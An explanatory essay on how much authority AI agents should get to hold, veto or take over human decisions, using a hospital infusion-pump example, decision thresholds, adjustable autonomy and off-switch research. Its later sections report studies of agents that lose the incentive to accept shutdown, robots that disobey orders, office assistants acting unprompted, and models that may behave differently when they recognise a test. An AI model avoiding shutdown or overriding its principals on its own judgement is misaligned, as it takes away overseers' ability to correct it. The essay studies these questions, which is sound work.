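# Deciding How Far to Trust AI Agents with Authority to Override People

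## What override authority is and what calibrated trust in it means

Override authority is permission for an agent to hold, veto or take over a decision that a person would otherwise make. The agent may be a simple controller with fixed rules or an AI agent. An AI agent is a program, often built on a large language model, that reads information about a situation, chooses a step and carries it out through other software or equipment. Engineers gave simple controllers some of this authority long before language models existed. Some cars brake when the driver has not, and some combat aircraft climb away from the ground when the pilot does not respond to a warning. The question of whether AI agents should have it too is mostly about emergencies, because the person in charge may then be late or wrong and nobody has much time to ask. The answer depends on how far people can trust the agent and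 what evidence they have for that trust.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to check drug infusions. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A doctor orders the drug, a nurse programs the pump, and before the pump starts, the agent compares the programmed rate with the order, the patient's weight, recent laboratory results and the hospital's dose limits. One night a doctor orders heparin, which slows blood clotting, at 12 millilitres an hour, and the nurse enters 120. The hospital could let the agent warn the nurse, hold the infusion, veto it, or set the rate to 12 itself. An hour later, a doctor treating a patient in shock orders noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, at a dose deliberately far above the hospital's usual limit. The agent has the same options, but all except the warning could keep the patient from getting a dose he needs within minutes.

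### Hold, veto and takeover

If the agent only warns, the nurse reads a message and still decides whether to press start, so a warning carries no override authority. In a hold, the agent pauses the decision until a person has reviewed it, and that person can then proceed. In a veto, the agent blocks the decision, and the person who made it cannot lift the block alone. In a takeover, the agent acts in the person's place. The hospital would have to settle four questions about each before switching the agent on.

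| | Can the nurse reverse it? | How fast? | Who learns of it? | When does the authority end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | Yes, after a review | Seconds, if the nurse may do the review | The nurse, and a second reviewer if the hospital wants one | When the reviewer confirms or corrects the order |
| Veto | Not alone | As long as it takes to reach a pharmacist or senior doctor | The nurse and whoever can lift the block | When that person lifts it, or the doctor writes a new order |
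| Takeover | Only if the pump has a control for taking back the dose | Seconds, but the drug already delivered stays in the patient | Perhaps nobody until later, unless the agent sounds an alarm | At a limit set beforehand, such as ten minutes or a nurse's return to the bedside |

The answers depend on staffing as much as on software. If the hospital wants a second nurse to review the hold and the only other nurse is busy with a resuscitation, the hold keeps the drug from the patient for as long as a veto would.

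Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make a similar distinction for cars. When a driver starts to change lanes while a faster car is approaching from behind, "soft protection" stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Under "hard protection", the car ignores the steering for a while and the driver cannot override it. Hard protection is therefore a veto, while soft protection is close to a hold, except that extra force on the wheel takes the place of a review.

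They also distinguish a driver who does something wrong from one who fails to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead suddenly slows. The distinction matters on the ward too, because an agent can hold or veto only a decision that someone has made. If a patient's blood pressure collapses while the nurse is at another bed, there is no order to block, so the agent can only raise an alarm or change the dose itself.

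For the braking case Inagaki and Sheridan work out what a machine gains by acting instead of warning. Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises a dangerous situation, *n* the probability that it correctly detects that the driver is not braking, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning in time. If the computer's two judgements fail independently of each other, then

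- a warning prevents the accident with probability *d* × *n* × *r*;
- automatic braking prevents it with probability *d* × *n*.

If, for illustration, *d* and *n* are 0.95 and *r* is 0.7, warning succeeds about 63% of the time and braking about 90%. Braking never has the lower success rate, since *r* cannot exceed 1. The computer mistakes a safe road for a dangerous one equally often in both designs, but a needless warning irritates the driver, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. Whether the higher success rate justifies letting the infusion agent act depends on how much harm its errors would do.

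### Who overrides whom

Much of the research uses "override" in the opposite sense, for a person overruling a machine. Hospital staff, for example, commonly use it for a clinician dismissing an alert. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) surveys work on people who supervise an agent and must accept or reject its recommendations. It opens with the example of a parole examiner who favours release when the agent recommends refusal. Such a supervisor can reject good advice or follow a mistaken agent, as operators of the Patriot missile system did when they trusted its targeting and shot down a Royal Air Force jet.

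An agent with override authority can make two kinds of error. It can make a false override, which reverses a decision that should have stood, or a missed override, which lets a harmful decision stand even though the agent had authority to stop it. Findings about supervisors who wrongly accept or reject advice do not directly apply here, because a person who cannot reverse the agent's decision, such as a nurse who cannot lift its veto, cannot correct a false override.

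Most workable designs would let the agent override some people and let others override the agent. For example, the nurse cannot lift the infusion agent's veto, but the pharmacist can. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, uses the term "governability" for oversight of the agent, meaning whether authorised people or supervisory mechanisms can observe, constrain or interrupt a running system, or transfer control of it.

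Agents can also override one another. Suppose a second program adjusts a sedative every few minutes based on readings from the patient's monitor, and the infusion agent blocks one of the adjustments. No person's decision has been overridden, and the hospital has to decide which program to believe. But if a doctor approved the second program's dosing plan, the infusion agent has in effect overridden the doctor.

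A person's own decisions sometimes conflict. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground-proximity alert by climbing at full thrust, but they did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier to descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that a mechanism to retract the brake could have prevented the crash and would have fitted the pilots' latest intention. Such a mechanism overrides a person's old decision in favour of their new one, which is much easier to defend than blocking the noradrenaline that the doctor has just ordered and still wants.

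### Trust, reliance and calibration

The idea of calibrating trust in a machine goes back to Muir, who proposed in 1987 that a supervisor should match trust to trustworthiness, a property of the machine, and use the machine accordingly. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) developed this idea into a model that many later researchers built on. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People who overtrust a machine expect more than it can do and misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust, or under-trust, leads people to underestimate useful machines and leave them idle, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Calibrated trust matches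 how reliable the agent is at a particular task under particular conditions.

Reliance is what people do with an agent, whether they follow it, delegate to it or countermand it. Lee and See place it at the end of a chain that runs from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour. Trust is an attitude, and factors such as workload, self-confidence and lack of time to engage the machine can keep people from acting on it. There is some experimental evidence that trust and reliance can differ. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke found that giving people information about an expert system helped them calibrate their confidence in its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that study and reports that the field has no single definition of appropriate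 trust and tends to confuse it with appropriate reliance. A study with "trust" in its title may therefore have measured trust or reliance.

This model fits override authority imperfectly because Lee and See mostly describe an operator who can engage automation or leave it off. A nurse facing a veto has no such choice, and the block works whether or not she trusts the agent, just as *r* drops out of the formula for automatic braking. The trust that matters most is then that of whoever grants the authority, such as a medication-safety committee, which has to calibrate that trust in advance. The nurse's trust still matters because it affects how carefully she checks her own entries and whether she looks for a way past the block.

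The committee could judge the agent correctly on average and still go wrong, because one level of trust cannot be right for an agent whose performance varies by task and conditions. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely trust reflects differences in capability, "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes one function from another, and "temporal specificity" for trust that changes as conditions change. The infusion agent might catch nearly every tenfold error with heparin but do badly on noradrenaline in shock. It might also work well at noon but poorly during a network fault that delays laboratory results by an hour.

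Cancro and colleagues point out that a supervisor cannot tell from 99% accuracy in testing whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the agent gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. An agent with high overall accuracy can also fail often in rare emergencies. If emergency orders make up 2% of the total and all of the agent's errors fall among them, an agent that is right on 99% of orders is wrong on half of the emergencies.

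### Levels of automation

The older way to describe a machine's authority is a scale. Sheridan and Verplank introduced it in their 1978 review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and Sheridan later published a simplified version with ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to stop it before it acts. From level 7 up the computer acts without waiting, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether and when it informs the person. At level 10 it ignores the person.

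*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels of automation separately to acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing an action. An infusion agent that only warns would have a high level of automation for the first two functions and a low level for the last.

According to Inagaki, the person is the final authority up to level 5, but not necessarily from level 6 upward. Many designers hold that people should always have final authority. Inagaki counters with Rouse's 1988 observation that the person who most needs help is likely to have the least attention to spare for requesting it. The objection to giving a computer authority to step in is that it can also fail, so operators have to watch it on top of their other work. Laboratory experiments have not settled the matter. In one that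 Inagaki describes, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to hand over a tracking task. In another, leaving the choice to the computer seemed better when workload could jump without warning.

An authority that exists only in emergencies has no fixed place on such a scale. Inagaki puts the ground-collision system for combat aircraft at level 6, but the system does nothing for most of a flight. When it predicts a collision, it warns the pilot. It does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard, but if the pilot does not respond, it flies the aircraft clear. The rating covers those few seconds but not what triggers the authority or when the pilot gets control back, so Inagaki wants designers to settle "who does what and when". Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, likewise treats who may invoke the automation as a separate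 decision from which functions to automate.

The scale also has no level for a machine that blocks a person's action. All ten levels concern actions that the computer proposes or performs, and the only veto, at level 6, belongs to the human. An infusion agent that can veto a dose but never chooses one would rank near the bottom of the scale, even though it can stop a nurse from starting the pump. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, question more broadly whether models of this type describe how people behave in complex real systems.

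### What could justify the trust

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and note that trust based on only one of these is often fragile. A committee deciding about the infusion agent could consider the agent's statements about itself, its scores on personality questionnaires, its conduct in staged emergencies, or its record in use. Asking the agent a question takes a minute, while building a field record may take years. Whichever evidence it uses, the committee needs a forecast of how often this agent will make a false or missed override in an emergency on this ward.

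A self-report is an agent's own statement of how it behaves, how it would behave, or how sure it is. The committee could describe the noradrenaline order and ask the agent what it would do. The answer helps only if it predicts what the agent does when such an order comes through the pump and nobody is asking. When the agent says it is 90% sure it should block an order, experts should agree about nine times in ten, and this must also hold for emergency orders taken on their own. Cancro and colleagues would disregard high confidence when there are also strong signs that the case lies outside the agent's training data. They also found that researchers use "confidence" to mean different things, including past accuracy in one study and a case's closeness to the training data in another, so the committee would need to know what the agent's confidence figure measures.

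A trait measure is a questionnaire score for a broad disposition, such as conscientiousness or agreeableness. To be useful, it would have to distinguish agents that override wrongly from agents that do not, on decisions the questionnaire never mentions. An experiment on people gives some reason for doubt. It used a "complacency" scale, which measures the general tendency to trust automation. Lee and See report that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) found that when the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. This is one condition of one experiment on humans, and it is not direct evidence about AI models.

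A simulated emergency is a staged crisis in which an agent or a person must act. Unlike a self-report or a questionnaire, it records behaviour. To justify giving an agent a veto, the results would have to predict error rates at the bedside, or at least rank rival agents correctly. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, simulation is limited by the fidelity of its model and the validity of its assumptions, and physical testing by the range of scenarios, the amount of exposure and the length of the trial. An AI model may also recognise the test and act differently.

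The field record requires the least extrapolation, only from last year's orders to next year's, although a single ward may see too few true emergencies in a year to estimate anything. The record also depends on the conditions that produced it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* limits every claim of trustworthiness to a particular system, set of tasks, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. The authority structure is easy to overlook. If the infusion agent could only warn for a year, that year's record would show which orders it flagged and how often nurses dismissed the flags. Even if the hospital widened the agent's authority in stages, the record would not show what nurses do once they cannot dismiss it. They might check their entries less carefully, or type in a false weight to get the pump running.

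## How much authority the costs of error justify

Even with a reliable forecast of how often the infusion agent will be wrong, the medication-safety committee would have to decide how much authority that forecast supports, which depends on the harm each error would do. If the agent misses the tenfold heparin error, the patient may bleed to death, whereas a needless hold on a routine antibiotic takes up about a minute of a nurse's time. Decision theory turns this comparison into a threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which the agent should override.

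### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the person's decision is harmful, given what the agent can observe. Let *B* be the harm that a right override averts and *C* the harm that a false one does. If the agent overrides, it averts *B* with probability *p* and does *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Overriding therefore beats letting the decision stand when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or, rearranged, *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

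Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If they are equal, the agent needs to be more than 50% sure, and if *B* is nine times *C*, 10% is enough.

Both quantities depend on comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a common definition of harm that makes this comparison, under which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. So *B* includes only the harm from the overdose that the override prevents, and it is smaller if a nurse would have spotted the wrong rate five minutes later anyway.

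Doctors have long used the same reasoning to decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. An example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a loss of 95 to an untreated disease, 15 to a treated one, 5 to unnecessary treatment, and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. Treatment reduces the loss by 80 if the patient is ill and adds 5 if not, so it is the better choice when the probability of illness is above 5/85, or about 5.9%. Horvitz (1999) applied the idea to software agents in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His program LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and used a threshold to decide whether to step in.

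### A hold and a veto from the same detector

As an invented example, suppose the ward's staff enter 100,000 infusion orders, of which 100 are dangerous. The agent detects 95% of the dangerous orders and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. It therefore raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8.7% of its alarms are correct. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 999 safe orders for every dangerous one.

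Now let a right override avert 50 units of harm, and let a needless hold cost 1 unit and a needless veto 10.

| | Threshold | Share of alarms that are right | Net harm averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | 1/51, about 2% | 8.7% | 95 × 50 − 999 × 1 = 3,751 |
| Veto | 10/60, about 17% | 8.7% | 95 × 50 − 999 × 10 = −5,240 |

The costs of error justify letting the detector hold an order but not veto it. Making it more sensitive would not change that, because even if it caught all 100 dangerous orders, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct. A veto would be justified if the detector raised false alarms on less than about 0.48% of safe orders. It would also be justified, without any improvement to the detector, on a ward where more than about 210 orders in 100,000 were dangerous.

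The table overstates the hold's benefit because it assumes that the reviewer always recognises a dangerous order. A tired nurse who confirms most held orders by habit will avert much less harm. With these figures, the hold is still worthwhile if reviewers catch at least 21% of the dangerous orders that the agent stops.

The averages can also hide where the harm is concentrated. Suppose 990 of the 999 false vetoes do 1 unit of harm each, and the other nine, all on orders for patients in shock, do 1,000 each. The average is still 10. If the hospital exempts patients in shock, the veto becomes worthwhile for all other patients, provided that few of the dangerous orders were for patients in shock. A committee would miss this if it only asked whether the agent should have a veto, so it should estimate *p*, *B* and *C* separately for each class of order, as far as the few emergencies in tests and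 field records allow.

The rate of dangerous orders may also change once people know that a machine can overrule them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examined umpires' calls in professional tennis before and after players could have them reviewed by Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system. Umpires called 49.0% of close balls "in" after the change, up from 42.8%. They made more mistakes on balls that landed out and fewer on balls that landed in.

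### Asking first

The agent could ask the doctor before it vetoes an order or takes over the pump. Asking resembles running a diagnostic test. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between.

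Let *q* be the probability that the person answers correctly and *d* the cost of the delay. Asking beats letting the order stand when

*q* × *p* × *B* − (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*) × *C* > *d*,

and it beats blocking at once when

*q* × (1 − *p*) × *C* − (1 − *q*) × *p* × *B* > *d*.

In the second condition, the doctor's answer prevents some false overrides but also lets some harmful orders through, and the net benefit has to justify the wait. For a veto with the costs above and a doctor who is right 90% of the time, the best choice depends on *p* as follows.

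| Cost of the delay | Let the order stand | Ask | Block without asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | below 4% | 4% to 57% | above 57% |
| 4 | below 11% | 11% to 36% | above 36% |
| 6 | below 15% | 15% to 21% | above 21% |
| 8 | below 17% | never | above 17% |

When delay does little harm, the agent should ask the doctor about its typical alarm, which is right 8.7% of the time. If the harm from delay is 4, the agent should let the order stand. At 8, there is no longer any point in asking, and the original threshold applies again. A less reliable doctor weakens the case for asking in much the same way. If she answers correctly only 60% of the time and the harm from delay is 1, asking is best only when the alarm has a 15% to 19% chance of being right.

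An emergency tends to raise *d* and lower *q*, because the doctor is busy with the patient and the agent learns little from a hurried "yes". This strengthens the case for acting without asking, but only if *p* is high. If the agent is unsure, the emergency is a reason to leave the doctor's order alone.

Developers of software agents often use simpler rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that irreversible actions should always need approval, and that actions that are costly, unfamiliar or affect other people deserve more scrutiny. These rules are reasonable stand-ins for a large *C* or an uncertain *p*, but they ignore the harm that waiting can do, such as when an infusion agent has to ask for approval while the patient's blood pressure is falling.

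Reviews also take up staff time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors feed into its later actions. If the expected harm of an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, people should review about a fifth of the actions. If the harm exceeds the cost of a review, they should review all of them. However, saving on human oversight can lead to more incidents. When the simulations in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25, people spent less time in control and incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20 in runs that began under AI control.

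### Adjustable autonomy

The table assumes that the doctor eventually answers. Because she may not, the agent needs a rule for how long to wait. Researchers say an agent has adjustable autonomy when it changes how much it decides for itself as the situation changes, handing decisions to a person and sometimes taking them back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) represents each plan for transferring decisions as a sequence. In the plan H(5)A, for example, a human has five minutes to decide, and the agent decides if no answer comes.

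They value a plan by the likely quality of each party's decision, the probability of a reply at each moment, and the loss from waiting until then. H(5)A gives the human five minutes to reply before the agent decides. For each moment in those five minutes, they take the quality of the human's decision, subtract the loss from waiting until then, and multiply the result by the probability of a reply at that moment. They add up the results for all the moments. For the case where no reply comes, they take the quality of the agent's decision, subtract the loss from waiting the full five minutes, multiply by the probability of no reply, and add this to the total.

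The agent should therefore eventually take the decision back if the expected harm from waiting longer comes to exceed the advantage of the human's judgement over its own. If harm builds up at a steady rate and the chance of a reply never changes, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because it faces the same comparison every minute. In many emergencies, however, harm builds up faster as time passes, and it is then better for the agent to plan to take over if nobody replies. The agent can also take a limited step that gives the human more time to reply, even if that step has drawbacks. On the ward, it might run the noradrenaline at the hospital's usual maximum while it pages the doctor about the higher dose.

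Scerri and his colleagues learned how much these costs matter from their own office assistants, the Electric Elves, which rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California. An early version learned from users' past choices when to ask them for a decision, and it acted on its own if they did not reply within five minutes. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation but an hour on a handheld device, so no single time limit suited both.

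The researchers replaced the fixed rule with a planner that weighed the costs in each situation. Ten people used it between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating the earlier serious mistakes. The evidence against a fixed time limit is fairly convincing, but the case for the planner is weaker because its designers were among its users and the worst outcome was a missed meeting.

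Their calculations also show that the benefit of asking before acting depends heavily on whether the user is there to answer. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking first had an expected value of 41.9, compared with 14.8 for acting alone and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first and acting alone both had an expected value of 14.6.

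### The off-switch game

So far the committee has set the agent's thresholds. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an agent that works out for itself whether to let a person overrule it. The model rests on five premises.

1. The agent's only aim is to do what is best for the person by her own standards.
2. It is unsure whether the action it is considering would be good or bad for her.
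3. She knows which it is and responds accordingly.
4. The agent can act at once, do nothing, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the agent off.
5. Waiting costs nothing, and the agent has no other way to learn what she wants.

If the infusion agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the noradrenaline dose is a mistake, then with the costs used above, blocking the order at once is worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = 14, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent announces the block and waits, the doctor allows it only when the dose is a mistake, which is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. Deferring is worth 6 more than blocking at once because the doctor prevents every false override.

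Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. Given the premises, the agent never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. It has no reason to disable its off switch, since it would be switched off only if the action were bad.

The result is weaker if the third premise is only partly true. If the doctor answers correctly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 26*q* − 6, so it beats acting at once only if she is right more than 77% of the time. An agent that is 90% sure the dose is a mistake gains at most 1 by waiting, and gains anything only if the doctor is right more than about 98% of the time. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect doctor, and should ignore a fallible one. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

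For an agent whose belief about the value *U* of its action follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from deferring is

*σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(correction).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and *π*′ measures how strongly her answer responds to that value. Pr(correction) is the probability that she reverses the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with the person's responsiveness to the action's value. The second is the agent's expected loss if its off switch were triggered at random.

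The paper models human error by assuming that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. That seems wrong for many emergencies. A nurse is no less likely to type 120 instead of 12 when the drug is as dangerous as heparin, and a doctor may judge worse under pressure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality, but someone would still have to find out which kind applies to staff on a hospital ward at night.

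In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but extra doubt made the agent more deferential and less helpful. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible.

Later papers mostly remove one premise at a time. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an agent can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if a programmer makes an error in its model of what people value. He would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, verified module rather than on a correct model of human values. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that the person's response would reveal her actual preferences.

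In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025), the person and the agent see different things, so the agent may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. If the infusion agent has a new potassium result that the doctor has not seen, her objection carries less information than the original game assumes. The agent could show her the result, and more communication never lowers the best payoff the pair can expect. However, Garber and colleagues found that a limited channel can make the agent defer less.

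*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent that learns people's values shuts down when it should. The agent must know what the person values, know everything the person has observed, and be able to shut down. The person must never request an unnecessary shutdown. A busy ward would rarely meet all four conditions.

The game gives a reason for a well-designed agent to defer, but it does not show that any existing agent reasons this way. Developers do not normally give a large language model an explicit probability distribution over its user's preferences. Testing is needed to determine whether such a model defers, and to whom.

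### Obedience to imperfect people

An agent that always obeys people will repeat their mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken, which the robot uses to infer what she wants. The paper measures the loss from obedience as the "autonomy advantage", the extra reward the robot earns by acting on its inference instead of the literal order.

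"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that an ideal robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two do equally well only when she makes no mistakes. The less reliable she is, the larger the ideal robot's advantage eventually becomes, though it takes longer to reach because her orders are noisier evidence of what she wants. Any robot that outperforms an obedient one must sometimes disobey.

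The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that lacked features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had followed every order. The noradrenaline order is a plausible case of a missing feature, because an agent that knows the dose limits but has no information about shock would be confident and wrong.

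The proposed remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and calculates how often it would otherwise have disobeyed the first order of a series. With one common method of inference, a robot whose model is right would almost never have disobeyed that first order. If the robot finds that it would often have disobeyed, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders was enough to improve the robots whose models had missing features. A hospital could run the infusion agent without authority and examine its disagreements with the doctors. The trial would need to be much longer, since ten routine orders would not reveal that the agent fails to recognise shock.

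*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Milli and colleagues suggest an agent's willingness to disobey is a feature, while Carey suggests it is a bug. Even so, Milli and colleagues advise that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. Override authority can be granted in degrees. A hold keeps some of the advantage of autonomy and does only modest harm if the agent's model is wrong, whereas a veto or takeover depends much more on that model being right.

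### Unknown costs and shared errors

The calculation is useful even though nobody on the committee knows whether 50 and 10 are the right values for the benefit of a prevented overdose and the harm of a needless veto. The decision depends only on whether the ratio between them is above a threshold. With 999 false alarms for every 95 correct ones, overriding is worthwhile when the benefit of a correct override is more than about 10.5 times the harm of a false one. The committee can debate whether preventing one dangerous infusion is worth 11 needless holds, and most members would probably say yes. Whether it is worth 11 needless vetoes is harder to decide, because any of them might keep a patient from an urgent drug.

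People may also disagree about the ratio because errors affect them differently. A nurse notices the interruptions, a patient notices the delayed drug, and the hospital's lawyers notice the overdose. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues make this point about medical treatment, where the threshold depends on clinicians' and patients' values. A threshold therefore includes a judgement about whose losses count, even when it looks like a technical setting.

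Shared errors are harder to handle because they may not show up in either party's overall error rate. Suppose the agent misses 5% of dangerous orders and the reviewing doctor misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of dangerous orders get past both. If the doctor also misses every order that the agent misses, 5% get past both, ten times as many. This could happen when both rely on a weight that someone recorded in pounds instead of kilograms. Asking the doctor first helps little here, because the doctor reads the same chart and confirms the mistake. A reviewer who weighs the patient again adds more protection than a more senior reviewer who reads the same chart.

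### Responsibility and consent

The threshold treats a death from a missed override and a death from a false one as equally bad. Some people will think that a hospital bears more responsibility when its own agent blocks a drug the patient needed than when the agent fails to catch a doctor's mistake. The committee can reflect that view by giving *C* more weight. Doubling *C* raises the threshold from about 2% to 4% for a hold and from 17% to 29% for a veto. The calculation does not determine the right weight. A doctor also cannot fairly be held responsible for a delay she had no power to end, so someone else has to accept responsibility for the veto before the agent uses it.

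Consent is harder to fit into *B* and *C*. If a competent patient has refused a treatment, a machine is not entitled to give it just because it would probably benefit him. A doctor's agreement that the agent may stop tenfold dosing errors does not extend to overruling her judgement about shock. Scerri and colleagues handled this by letting users forbid particular actions in advance, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. The planner then chose the best plan that broke no rule, however much better a forbidden plan might have been.

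Permission given in advance also has a weakness, because people have to foresee the cases it will cover. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that users wrote beforehand with prompts that asked them at the time. The written rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the odds of blocking an agent that overreached were only about a third as high. Participants reported no clear difference in how much control they felt. A doctor who signs a general consent form for the infusion agent could be in the same position. A narrower form that named the drugs and the size of the error would leave her less to foresee.

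## Personality and trait questionnaires given to AI models

Questionnaire scores would help the medication-safety committee assess the infusion agent only if they predicted how often it would be wrong. A vendor could report that its model scores high on conscientiousness and low on neuroticism, and the committee could compare such scores across rival products in an afternoon.

### How a model answers a questionnaire

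Most studies of AI models use the Big Five, five broad traits that psychologists commonly use to describe human personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory contains 44 statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". A person rates each statement from 1 to 5. The psychologist then reverses the ratings for statements that describe the opposite of a trait and averages the ratings for each trait.

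A researcher can show the model one statement at a time, together with the scale, and tell it to reply with a single number. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) instead calculated how probable each rating was as the model's continuation of the prompt, and ranked the ratings to find its answer. They gave each statement its own prompt, so one answer could not affect the next.

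Psychologists test whether a questionnaire works by giving it to many people. To get varied answers from a single model, researchers change the prompt or the sampling settings and ask again. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short biographies, including one of a person who blogs about saltwater aquariums, with five versions of the instructions and five of the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The scores therefore describe how the model answers in a range of assigned roles, and checking drug infusions would be a different role.

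### What predictive validity requires

A questionnaire first has to be reliable, which means that statements about the same trait should get consistent answers. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with *k* statements,

*α* = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single statements / variance of the total score).

Alpha is 0 if the answers vary independently and approaches 1 if they rise and fall together. The scores should also correlate with scores on another test of the same trait (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of other traits (discriminant validity).

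A model could pass all these checks and still behave in ways its scores do not predict, much as people's trust scores can differ from what they do with a machine. To have predictive validity, the scores must correlate with behavior that researchers record separately from the questionnaire. The researchers should also state beforehand whether they expect each correlation to be positive or negative, because with enough traits and tasks, some correlation will appear by chance.

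A correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1. If scores and behaviour both follow normal distributions, and one agent of a randomly chosen pair has the higher score, the probability that it also ranks higher on the behaviour is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π.

This is 56% when *r* is 0.2 and 63% when *r* is 0.4, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even with a strong correlation, the committee could only use the scores to rank the agents. It could not estimate from them how many of an agent's vetoes would be false, which the threshold calculation requires.

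The committee has to choose between agents, so it needs questionnaire scores that distinguish one agent from another. Many studies instead test whether a single model's scores and behaviour change together when its prompt or settings change. A model could fail that test and still differ from other models in ways a questionnaire can detect.

### Broad traits and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, meaning models with further training to follow instructions. They ranged from a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to a LLaMA model with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the capacity to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. It then did tasks that Han and colleagues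 adapted from experiments on people:

- **Risk.** The model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card cost points and ended the game.
- **Bias.** It matched names from two social groups with contrasting words, such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty.** It answered factual questions, half of which contained invented names or things, and rated its confidence twice. The researchers checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether the two ratings agreed.
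- **Sycophancy.** It answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to match the user counted as sycophancy.

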